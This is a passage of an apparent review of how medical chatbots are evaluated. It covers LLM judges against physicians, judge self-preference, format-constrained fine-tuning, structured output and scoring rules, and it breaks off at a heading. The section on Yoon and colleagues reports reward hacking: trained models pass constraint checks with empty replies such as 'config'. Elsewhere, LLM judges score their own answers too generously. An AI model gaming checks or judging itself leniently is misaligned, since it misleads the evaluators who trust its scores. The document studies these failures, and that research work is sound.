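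In *MedRealMM*, the judges were stricter than the physicians. The physician panel gave Claude Opus 4.7's answers an average score of 59.5%, while the three judges gave them between 49.3% and 52.7%. Most of the difference came from criteria that reward good behaviour. GPT-5's agreement with the physicians, measured by AC1, was 0.77 on these criteria and 0.92 on those that penalise errors. AC1 tends to be high when one verdict is rare, and a strong model seldom triggers a penalty, so the higher figure is weak evidence that judges are especially good at spotting errors. Kappa or the raw counts would show whether the judges and physicians picked out the same errors.

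Zheng and colleagues found the same strictness on a larger scale. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. Strictness does little harm to a ranking if it affects all models equally, but here it did not quite do so. They also scored the models with a small judge, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained on physicians' verdicts. Both judges ranked GPT-5.2 first, but only two models appeared in both judges' top three.

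Judges can be stricter or more lenient than physicians. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three models was consistently stricter than panels of experts. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), where the task was to decide whether a model's response was appropriate, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. A developer therefore has to measure whether judges are too strict or too lenient on each task before correcting for it.

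### Studies in which judges did badly

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two other studies that found much weaker agreement. In a multicentre study by Shi and colleagues (2026), more than 400 physicians rated outputs on real, anonymised cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. Williams and colleagues (2026) compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of these, and combining the judges into a jury helped little.

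Bokov and colleagues also had trouble getting their judge to match physicians' ratings. They built a system in which language models play several specialists and write a second opinion on a difficult case. Six physicians rated such opinions from 0 to 3 on several criteria, and the researchers then searched for judge instructions that would reproduce the ratings. On cases set aside for checking, the judge's average error was 0.78 points with the selected instructions, compared with 0.86 without added guidance.

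The error varied widely between criteria. It was 0.33 for whether the panel had the right specialists, 0.50 for the treatment plan, 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. A judge that answered 1.5 every time could never be wrong by more than 1.5 points, so 1.67 is very poor, although some of that error may come from penalties for calls that returned no usable score. The sample was also small, with at most 30 cases. Still, a developer who saw only the average of 0.78 wouldn't know that the judge was much less reliable on safety than on treatment.

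Judges can also get the order of models wrong. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) asked medical specialists and language models to compare the same answers to questions that clinicians had asked in practice. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which model was best but not on the order of the rest. *Kendall's tau* measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 if they are reversed to 1 if they are identical. It averaged −0.200 with GPT-5.5 as the judge and −0.067 with a jury of models. The judges also reported larger gaps between models than the specialists did.

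### What separates good results from bad ones

The favourable studies mostly asked judges narrow questions, such as whether an answer meets one written criterion, while the unfavourable ones mostly asked for a rating or a preference on a broad quality. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a study of mental health conversations that found very little agreement with human raters, and suggests that the study's ten-point scale and overly broad criteria may explain this. A scale can lower agreement because two raters with the same opinion of an answer may still score it differently, one giving it a 6 and the other an 8.

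Many of the better-performing judges also had something to check the answer against. Philipp and colleagues gave theirs a reference answer to each question, Du and colleagues supplied values from the record, and the jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* had a reference standard for each case.

However, a reference answer doesn't make up for a vague criterion. Bokov and colleagues gave their judge the correct diagnosis only when it scored the final conclusion, and it did worst on that criterion. The criterion combined clarity, agreement with the diagnosis, use of evidence and proper expression of uncertainty, so a physician and a judge could agree on all four and still weight them differently.

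These studies differ in language, models and measure of agreement, among other things, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters. Bokov and colleagues' search is more direct evidence that wording matters, because it changed only the judge's added instructions. The error on factual accuracy fell from 1.22 with the best starting instructions to 0.63 with the best later version, while the error on safety rose slightly, from 1.00 to 1.07.

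By these standards, the pre-consultation judge has a fairly favourable task. It answers one true-or-false question, and it can check the conversation to see whether the information is new. It has nothing comparable to check when deciding whether the information is necessary for the diagnosis, so it probably agrees with physicians less on that point.

### Do physicians set a ceiling?

A judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other if the physicians' disagreements are mostly random slips. Suppose each physician gives the majority's verdict 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two physicians then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of outputs, while a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with each of them on 90%.

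In ClinConsensus, a judge trained on physicians' verdicts seems to have agreed with two groups of physicians more than the groups agreed with each other. The two groups agreed at a macro F1 of 0.772, averaged over the 11 models whose answers they scored. The trained judge reached 0.844 with one group and 0.808 with the other. GPT-5.1, which had no such training, averaged 0.759, and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.777 before training.

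The trained judge may have had an advantage, though. Zheng and colleagues trained it on verdicts about 12 models' answers and tested it on answers from 11 other models. Physicians had scored all 23 models on the same 250 cases, so the judge had probably seen the test criteria applied to other answers and could have learned how these physicians interpreted each criterion. A developer who wrote new criteria couldn't count on the same agreement.

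In the German study, whether the best judge looks better than a physician depends on how physician agreement is measured. Pairs of physicians agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.612. Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine, which gave 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten, so it looks better than a physician by the first measure and slightly worse by the second. The second is fairer because it compares both the judge and the physician with a majority, which is more stable than one person's verdicts.

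These physicians' disagreements probably cluster on the same difficult answers. Each physician agreed with the majority of the others on 88.3% of answers. If the disagreements were random slips, independent and equally likely on every answer, pairs of physicians would agree on about 79% of answers. They agreed on 84.1%, so random slips don't explain all the disagreement.

Physicians can also disagree because they read a criterion differently. In one ClinConsensus case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and had nearly fainted. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview but left implicit some of the specific advice in the criteria, such as when to seek emergency care. The two groups' verdicts on this answer had a macro F1 of 0.253, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, compared with 0.921 on another model's answer to the same case. Some physicians apparently accepted general advice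 as meeting a specific criterion and others didn't. No judge can match both readings, so in cases like this the physicians' disagreement limits how closely a judge can agree with them. Specifying in the criterion whether implied advice counts would raise the limit for everyone.

The same could happen with the word "necessary" in the pre-consultation judge's prompt, because some physicians will read it more literally than others and a judge can follow only one reading.

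When groups of raters have different standards, a judge can agree well with one group and hardly at all with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. Using a judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

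Even two clinicians can be an unrepresentative sample. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the author and one clinician agreed on 47 of 50 items (kappa 0.88), but that clinician's kappa with a second, independent clinician was 0.47. If the study had used only the first pair, raters would have seemed to agree almost completely on the task. Lim and colleagues' check rests on two experts, so adding a third and fourth from outside the project would be more informative than having the same two score another few hundred samples.

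### Judges that score their own answers

A judge may also be more generous to some models than to others, which matters more for a comparison than general strictness. *Self-preference* is a tendency to score one's own outputs too favourably. Philipp and colleagues measured it by comparing each judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of judges from other model families. With $S(A, r)$ equal to 1 if judge $A$ marks answer $r$ correct and 0 otherwise, $\bar{S}(r)$ for the average verdict of the other families' judges, and $R$ for the set of $A$'s own answers,

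$$\Delta(A) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[S(A, r) - \bar{S}(r)\right].$$

Four of the five models that judged their own answers marked more of them correct than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, marked 4.4 points fewer. When judging another model from their own family, judges also marked more answers correct than the outside judges did in five of six comparisons.

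This formula can't fully separate self-preference from general leniency. A judge that marked every model's answers correct 10 points more often would get a $\Delta$ of about 10 without favouring itself. Subtracting the judge's difference on unrelated models' answers would remove that effect.

Other studies also provide evidence of self-preference. GPT-5.5, the judge whose ranking correlated negatively with the specialists', strongly favoured its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility. Bokov and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as their judge, and it ranked itself second of eight models on final reports, only 0.03 to 0.04 points ahead of the third on the 3-point scale. They acknowledge that self-preference may have affected this result. According to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the preference partly reflects how familiar a text is to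 the judge, so a judge could also favour models that write like it.

Lim and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored its own questions within one percentage point of those from three sizes of Gemma 3 without extra training. A bias half as large as the smallest positive one in the German study would be enough to change that order. Their main comparison is less vulnerable to this bias because it compares versions of the same small models, which don't include GPT-4.1-mini. A judge from a fourth model family would avoid the problem.

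#### Repeatable verdicts and missing doubts

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. Bokov and colleagues' judge had the same problem when scoring the coherence of clinical reasoning. Its average error on the cases set aside for checking was 0.89 points in each of three runs.

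Agreement between different judges is weak evidence for the same reason. In *MedRealMM*, the three judges agreed with each other at an AC1 of 0.87 to 0.89, more closely than any of them agreed with the physicians. They probably share some mistakes, and a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the judges make. This may be why results for juries are mixed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* cites a jury of three models that agreed with clinicians better than clinicians agreed with each other. In the German study, the best jury of five reached a kappa of 0.695, while its strongest member reached 0.694 alone.

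Judges also rarely abstain. Philipp and colleagues let physicians and models abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained.

The pre-consultation judge can't answer "unsure" because its prompt requires true or false. Adding that option would let a developer send doubtful turns to a physician, but it would help only if the judge chose "unsure" on turns it would otherwise get wrong. Philipp and colleagues measured how often judges abstained, which doesn't show whether they abstained on the answers they would otherwise have misjudged.

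## Experiments that measure format and usefulness together

Scoring the same turns for both format and usefulness can show whether a change that improves one harms the other. Lim and colleagues did this while training small models to act as their pre-consultation chatbot.

### Training on short and long consultations

Lim and colleagues used *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing language model further on examples of the task. Their examples were about 8,000 consultations in which 40 licensed doctors questioned simulated patients. The consultations had four to twelve turns; 69% had six or fewer, and only 111 had twelve.

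They made three training sets from this collection. The first was a sample of 1,000 consultations with the same skew towards short ones, and the second was the whole collection. The third, the *uniform* set, had 111 consultations of each length from four to twelve turns, 999 in all. Each trained model then questioned the same 100 simulated patients, whose profiles medical professionals had curated. OpenAI's o4-mini played the patients.

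The table gives the format satisfaction rate (FCSR) first and the task satisfaction rate (TCSR) second.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Skewed, 1,000 | Skewed, 8,000 | Uniform, 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.361 / 0.872 | 0.960 / 0.824 | 0.966 / 0.811 | 0.967 / 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.363 / 0.783 | 0.922 / 0.746 | 0.914 / 0.737 | 0.927 / 0.812 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.577 / 0.880 | 0.972 / 0.843 | – | 0.976 / 0.896 |
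| Gemma 3 27B | 0.863 / 0.884 | 0.963 / 0.853 | – | 0.964 / 0.901 |

Fine-tuning on skewed data taught Gemma 3 4B the format, but the share of its turns that failed on clinical utility rose from 12.8% to 17.6%. After fine-tuning on uniform data, the share was 10.9%, and the model followed the format just as well. So learning the format doesn't by itself make the questions worse.

Fine-tuning on the skewed data still produced a far more usable chatbot than no fine-tuning. At least 78.4% of its turns met all six constraints, since 4.0% failed on format and 17.6% on utility. Without fine-tuning, at most 36.1% did.

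Lim and colleagues don't report margins of error or how many turns they scored. If each consultation had ten turns, chance could easily produce a difference of three percentage points between two TCSRs, and somewhat more because turns from the same consultation resemble each other. The 6.7-point gap between skewed and uniform data is too large to be due to chance. But chance could explain the 1.9-point advantage of uniform data over no fine-tuning, and the 1.3-point drop when the model trained on 8,000 skewed consultations instead of 1,000. The order was the same for every model, which is somewhat reassuring, though all the models questioned the same 100 patients.

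#### Format inertia

Lim and colleagues call the failure *format inertia*. In a long consultation, the model reuses earlier question patterns, so it keeps to the right format but stops collecting new information. They distinguish this from a general decline over long conversations, in which the format would deteriorate too.

To measure repetition, they compared each question with all the earlier ones in the consultation and kept the highest similarity, once for wording and once for meaning. For wording, they used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words across both. "When did you start feeling sick?" and "When did the symptoms start?" ask for the same fact but share only three of eight words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.375. For meaning, they used *cosine similarity*, which compares lists of numbers that represent the two questions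 and can be high for such pairs.

Both measures rose from turn to turn in the models trained on skewed data. Some rise is expected even without repetition, because later questions have more earlier ones to resemble. But the models without fine-tuning showed no such trend, so this probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

Failures on clinical utility were also most common at the turn numbers that were rarest in the skewed data. The skew may not have caused these failures, though, because late turns are harder for any chatbot. By the twelfth question, most of the obvious questions have already been asked.

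#### Long consultations or difficult patients?

Lim and colleagues describe the link between the skewed lengths and the worse questions as causal. The experiment shows that the choice of training sample matters, but the samples differ in more than length. They note that short consultations often involve minor conditions, while long ones tend to involve patients who need a complex history. A third of the consultations in the uniform set have ten or more turns, compared with 7% of the whole collection, so the uniform set probably also has many more difficult cases. The model may have improved because its training data included more late turns, more complicated patients, or both.

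The run with 8,000 consultations did worse than the run with the uniform set, even though it included more consultations of ten turns or more (536 against 333). So the model's problem can't simply be that it was trained on too few long consultations or difficult patients. The total amount of data doesn't explain the result either, since the full collection has about six times as many turns as the uniform set. The runs do differ in the share of training data that long consultations and difficult patients make up.

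A further experiment could separate length from difficulty by cutting off each long consultation after its sixth turn and training a model on what remains. The training data would then include the difficult patients but none of the late turns. If this model's questions were as good as the uniform model's, the difficult patients would explain the quality of those questions. A developer with a collection like this one can use uniform sampling without knowing the answer. But a developer planning to write long artificial consultations about simple complaints would need to know, because those consultations would help only if length itself matters.

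### Rewarding a model for passing the checks

Lim and colleagues' models learned by imitating doctors and were not rewarded for passing a format check. Yoon and colleagues studied training that includes such a reward.

The researchers first tested current models on IFBench, the benchmark of unfamiliar constraints that programs can check. They recorded *constraint satisfaction*, the percentage of prompts on which a reply passes the programs' checks under loose scoring, and *response quality*, the average rating from three judges on a scale from 1 to 10. Models with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. All the models answered well without the constraint, so the low ratings don't mean the models couldn't do the tasks.

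In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 for quality but received full marks from the program.

For the training experiment, Yoon and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several replies to a prompt and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward was the share of the prompt's constraints that a reply passed. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with and without a reasoning mode, and Tülu 3 8B. The averages over the five models show the effect of this training alongside the results of CALIF, their proposed remedy.

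| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Change in quality where the model already passed | Change in quality where it newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 | – | – |
| Checker reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 | −1.26 | −2.05 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 | +0.01 | −0.28 |

One prompt was to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model wrote three clear sentences that passed the check and scored 7 for quality. After training on the checker reward, the model answered only "config", which also passed. This is *reward hacking*, where a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

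#### How CALIF works

CALIF starts from the observation that a good reply has to satisfy the constraints and also be a plausible answer to the request. In terms of probability, for a request $x$, constraints $c$ and reply $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The checker reward stands in for the first factor and ignores the second. CALIF estimates the second with the model as it was before training. It gives that model the request without the constraints and calculates how probable it finds the reply, as an average over the reply's tokens:

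$$\ell(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y_1 \mid x) + \log \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log \pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})}{n},$$

where $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the reply and $\pi$ is the probability that the original model gives each one after reading the request and the tokens before it. A value closer to zero means a more probable reply. "Config" would get a very low value as an explanation of some code.

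Simply adding this probability to the reward doesn't work, because highly repetitive text is also highly probable. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on Qwen3 1.7B, the average reply grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF therefore rewards replies whose value falls within a range. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The values of these two replies, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, set the bottom and top of the range. With $v$ for the checker reward, the new reward is

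$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell(y) < \ell_0,\\ v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell(y) \le \ell_1,\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell(y) > \ell_1. \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[v>0]$ is 1 if the reply passes at least one check and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. (If $\ell_0$ happens to be higher than $\ell_1$, replies up to $\ell_1$ earn $v$ and the rest earn nothing.)

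Suppose the range for a prompt runs from −1.25 to −0.80 and three replies pass the check. A curt reply at −5.05 gets a reward of 1, a proper answer at −0.84 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.30 gets 0. The bonus of 0.1 is small, but it is enough to favour the proper answer because this kind of training compares replies to the same prompt.

Both ends of the range are necessary. Qwen3 1.7B reached a quality of 4.01 with both, 3.51 without the upper end, and 2.16 without the lower end, which was no better than with the checker reward alone.

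Constraint satisfaction rose by 7.7 points with CALIF, compared with 18 points for the models trained only on the checker reward. Much of that extra improvement may not have been useful, given how those models achieved it. On three further benchmarks that use written rubrics, the CALIF models beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while the checker-reward models beat them in 14.

Yoon and colleagues also tried a bonus for replies that a judge rated highly. Compared with CALIF, the bonus gave better response quality in three of four tests but lower constraint satisfaction in all four. CALIF also requires fewer resources, since it doesn't need a judge to rate every reply during training.

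#### A judge that prefers long answers

The quality ratings may exaggerate the damage. One of the five criteria in the judges' prompt is depth, which means covering the topic "thoroughly, with sufficient detail". Some constraints rightly shorten an answer. A reply that can't use any word more than five times has to be fairly brief, and a judge following this prompt could mark it down for that. Under the checker reward, quality fell most on constraints about words, where the replies also became much shorter.

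This can't fully explain the drop, however, because quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the models passed the checks both before and after training. The constraint on these prompts hadn't changed, and the earlier replies show that a better answer was possible within it. With CALIF, quality on such prompts stayed the same. Results on newly passed prompts are harder to compare, because the two methods didn't have the same set of them.

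The same prompt would work poorly for judging the pre-consultation chatbot, whose questions should be short. CALIF also might not prevent format inertia. "When did the cough start?" is a probable question for a doctor to ask, so repeating it could fall inside the range and earn the bonus. A reward for the chatbot would need a term for new information.

### Forbidden words in a guessing game

In the game of Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using five forbidden words, which are the most obvious clues. This ban is a format constraint, and people's guesses directly test whether the description is useful. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had language models describe the words on 194 Italian Taboo cards in at most 30 words each.

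They used Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that they ran with and without its reasoning mode. Each model first described the words without knowing that anything was forbidden. The researchers then tried several ways of enforcing the rule:

- *Prompting* lists the forbidden words in the instructions and bans other words with the same root.
- *Blocking* checks each word as the model writes it. If the word is forbidden, the software goes back and makes the model choose a different token.
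- *Steering* changes the model's internal activations to push it away from the forbidden concepts, without telling it about them. They tried this only with Gemma.

An *exact* violation uses a forbidden word, and a *morphological* violation uses only a related form, such as "driver" when "drive" is forbidden. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. In the last column, Gemma is the guesser, and a card counts if the first token of the right word is among Gemma's ten most likely tokens.

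| Describer | Method | Exact violations | Morphological violations only | Gave away the answer | Guessed within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No rule | 101 | 24 | 3 | 48 |
| | Prompting | 5 | 9 | 3 | 22 |
| | Blocking | 0 | 0 | 7 | 33 |
| | Steering | 61 | 23 | 2 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | No rule | 107 | 29 | 25 | 34 |
| | Prompting | 31 | 17 | 6 | 36 |
| | Blocking | 0 | 1 | 34 | 48 |
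| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | No rule | 89 | 34 | 8 | 42 |
| | Prompting | 2 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| | Blocking | 2 | 1 | 24 | 40 |

Candussio and colleagues describe guessability as "broadly stable" across the methods, which fits some of their results better than others. When gpt-oss-20b ran without reasoning, prompting cut its rule violations from 136 to 48 and did not make its descriptions harder to guess. For Gemma, prompting removed most violations but also more than halved the number of words the guesser found. With gpt-oss-20b as the guesser, fewer words were found after prompting for all three describers.

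Blocking looks better, but the column for descriptions that give away the answer complicates this. The prompt did not forbid the models from using the target word itself. With its usual clues blocked, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning wrote the target word in 34 of its 194 descriptions, which may be why the word was so often easy to guess. A checker for forbidden words passes all 34, although each one loses the game.

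People also guessed the words, and found 38% from descriptions written with blocking, 31% with steering and 23% with prompting. These figures rest on only about 63, 29 and 64 descriptions, so the order could be partly due to chance. Steering also broke another format rule, as 45% of its descriptions in this part of the study slipped out of Italian into another language.

The rule makes words harder to guess, since the forbidden words are the best clues, but people still did well at the game. When they prepared their descriptions, they followed the rule 97.5% of the time, and other people guessed 85% of the words. When they described words spontaneously, they followed it 82% of the time, and others guessed 95%. The models' poor results are therefore mostly due to the models rather than the rule.

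Compliance did less damage here than in Yoon and colleagues' study, possibly because these models had no reward to exploit. The study also avoids a judge's bias toward long answers, because each word is scored as guessed or not guessed. A developer could test the pre-consultation chatbot similarly, by giving a doctor only the patient's answers and asking for the most likely diagnoses.

### Does structured output harm reasoning?

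The chatbot has to write YAML, and researchers disagree about whether a model reasons less well when its answer must have such a structure. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute. It compared ordinary text with JSON, XML and YAML, testing five models on school mathematics, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects as people swap them. Accuracy was usually lower with the structured formats, and stricter ways of imposing them generally lowered it further.

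Classification tasks showed a different pattern. In one, models had to choose a diagnosis from 49 diseases, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, which makes the model produce valid JSON. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restricted format prevented errors in selecting an answer.

Some of the losses have simpler explanations than worse reasoning. In the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasons. Because the model generates text in order, it wrote each answer before any reasoning that could have informed it.

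Unreadable replies also matter. With a YAML schema, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B in mathematics fell from 75.1% to 46.1%, but a program couldn't parse a third of its YAML replies in that task. Do, Nguyen Ngoc and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, propose a correction for this, which divides the score by the share of replies in the right format:

$$\text{estimated true score} = \frac{\text{score counting only well-formatted replies}}{\text{share of well-formatted replies}}.$$

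For Llama 3 8B this gives 46.1/0.668, or about 69%. Most of the loss disappears if the unreadable replies were right as often as the others. They may well have been right less often, since a model could fail to follow the format most often on the hardest problems.

#### The rebuttal

*Say What You Mean* (Kurt, November 2024) is a rebuttal to Tam and colleagues. Kurt works for .txt, which sells tools for structured output and so has an interest in the result, but the central complaint is easy to check. Tam and colleagues used different prompts for the two conditions, and one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON.

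Kurt repeated the three tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts. Accuracy was higher with enforced structure than without it on all three: 78% versus 77% in mathematics, 77% versus 73% for the last letters, and 44% versus 41% for the shuffled objects.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced these results but noticed that Kurt's prompt asked for JSON in both conditions on two of the tasks. The comparison could therefore show only whether enforcing the structure hurts performance, not whether asking for it does. When Castillo let the model answer in ordinary text in the unstructured condition, Llama 3 8B still did about equally well in both.

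GPT-4o-mini scored about the same in both formats on two tasks, but on the shuffled objects task it scored 95.1% in ordinary text and 89.8% with an enforced JSON schema. After Castillo added three worked examples to the prompts, it scored 92.7% in ordinary text and 65.9% with the schema. Castillo changed the prompts to try to close the gap, but couldn't.

#### Separating the request from the enforcement

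*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Ten models answered questions in mathematics, science and logic under three conditions: in ordinary text; with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX; and with the same request plus a decoder that blocks any token the format doesn't allow. To avoid counting unreadable replies as wrong, the researchers also looked for the answer in replies that broke the format.

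Among the six models with downloadable weights, just asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it when the researchers only asked for the format. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when asked for the format, and sometimes became more accurate.

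Enforcement can still do serious harm in some cases. GPT-5.4 nano performed well with enforced JSON, but with enforced XML its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders instead of answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that enforcing a format did more harm than requesting it. Enforcement lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points but Qwen3 8B's by only 1.2. Because the effect varies so much between models, an average over them is a poor guide to how the model in a developer's product will perform.

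*The Constraint Tax* (2026) shows how a format score can hide wrong answers. It tested small models with a schema that allowed an answer but no reasoning. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and software that received them would have had no error message to flag the mistake.

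#### Room to reason

Describing a schema makes a prompt longer, and the added length could also explain a loss in accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, controlled for this with a third prompt that asked for the same content as the JSON schema, but in prose. The problems came from competition mathematics, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
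|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku's loss seems to come largely from the length limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON replies. With four times the limit, Haiku reached 84.0%. The cut-off replies may also explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss in the same model. GPT-4o-mini's replies weren't cut off, and a higher limit hardly helped it, so its loss must have another cause. Fan thinks working out the answer competes with keeping to the format in models near the limit of their ability. This explanation fits the results but is hard to test from outside the model.

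When Fan later repeated a test with the detailed schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, which makes its stable result less certain. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the company's servers, because the other conditions gave the same results as before.

The size of the schema greatly affected scores. Fan's detailed schema had 1,774 characters and asked for several kinds of analysis. With a simple schema that had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly higher than without JSON in the same set of tests. A schema with only an answer field did not hurt Haiku's score, but it cut GPT-4o's from 56.3% to 17.0% because it left no room for reasoning. Adding the reasoning field brought GPT-4o back up to 58.7%.

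Letting the model answer first and format afterwards recovers most of the remaining lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues had models write an ordinary answer and then convert it in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy over doing both at once in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Fan got similar results from a single prompt that told the model to reason before writing the JSON.

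The better-controlled comparisons therefore support a narrower claim than the one that started the dispute. Many smaller models score a few points lower on difficult problems when asked for structured output, while some newer models score no lower. Most of the very large losses have a specific cause, such as an answer that comes before the reasoning, a reply that breaks off, or a decoder poorly suited to the model.

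The chatbot's YAML has a field for the question and another for the options, but none for reasoning, so a model that doesn't reason before it replies starts by writing the question. A developer could add a field before the question, where the model notes what the patient has already said and which diseases remain possible, and have the app hide that field from the patient. The checker would then have to accept a third label. It is unknown whether this would produce better questions, because these experiments used mathematics, logic and exam questions, and choosing what to ask a patient may need a different kind of reasoning. Comparing the TCSR with and without the extra field on the same patients would show whether the field helps a given model.

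## Combining verdicts into scores

To compare two versions of a chatbot, a developer has to reduce thousands of verdicts to a few numbers. The rule for doing this can determine which version looks better, even if every verdict is correct.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The format satisfaction rate (FCSR) counts a turn only if it meets all five format constraints. If a chatbot meets each constraint independently on 98% of turns, it meets all five on $0.98^5 = 90.4\%$ of turns.

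The same multiplication applies across the turns of a consultation. In Lim and colleagues' training experiment, Gemma 3 4B reached an FCSR of 0.966 with the 8,000 skewed consultations. If turns fail independently, the probability that a 12-turn consultation has no format failure is $0.966^{12} = 0.66$, so about a third of such consultations have at least one.

Turns probably don't fail independently, because a model that drops the YAML once may copy its mistake in later turns. The share of consultations with at least one failure could be anywhere from 3.4%, if the failing consultations fail on every turn, to 40.8%, if no consultation has more than one failure. Counting the affected consultations would give the exact share.

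This rule suits some constraints better than others, because one unreadable turn may stop the app and end the consultation, whereas one useless question only takes a few seconds of the patient's time. With Gemma's task satisfaction rate (TCSR) of 0.811, the same calculation gives only 8% of 12-turn consultations without a useless question. In the other 92%, the doctor may still have learned everything important from the remaining questions.

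### Averages, weights and gates

An evaluator can also give partial credit. The table shows three faulty turns scored in four ways. The invented weights are 5 points for clinical utility, 3 each for structure and language, and 1 for each of the other rules. The gate gives zero to any turn in the wrong language or with unreadable YAML.

| Turn | Average of six verdicts | Weighted | Weighted, with gate | All-or-nothing |
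|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful Korean question without the 요? ending | 83% | 93% | 93% | 0% |
| Useful question in French | 67% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated question in perfect format | 83% | 64% | 64% | 0% |

The plain average penalizes a missing polite ending as much as a useless question. The weights fix that, but the French question still scores higher than the repeated one, although a Korean patient may not be able to read French. A gate makes more sense for rules like the language requirement, where a violation makes the rest of the turn worthless.

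*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, uses a gate in an Arabic version of IFEval. A reply scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, no matter how many of the other instructions it follows. But this gives very different failures the same score. Falcon-H1-7B followed every instruction on 77.1% of the English prompts and 31.9% of the Arabic ones, and readers can't tell from these scores whether it ignored the Arabic instructions or answered in the wrong language. Publishing the share of replies that the gate rejected would help.

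The results table in *Jais 2* also shows how partial credit can change a ranking. Qwen2.5 72B beat Jais 2 70B on the share of Arabic prompts with every instruction followed, by 67.3% to 66.6%, but lost on the share of individual instructions, by 74.1% to 74.5%. (The report's text gives lower figures for Jais 2 70B than its table does, and with those Qwen leads on both.)

### The share of turns that pass everything

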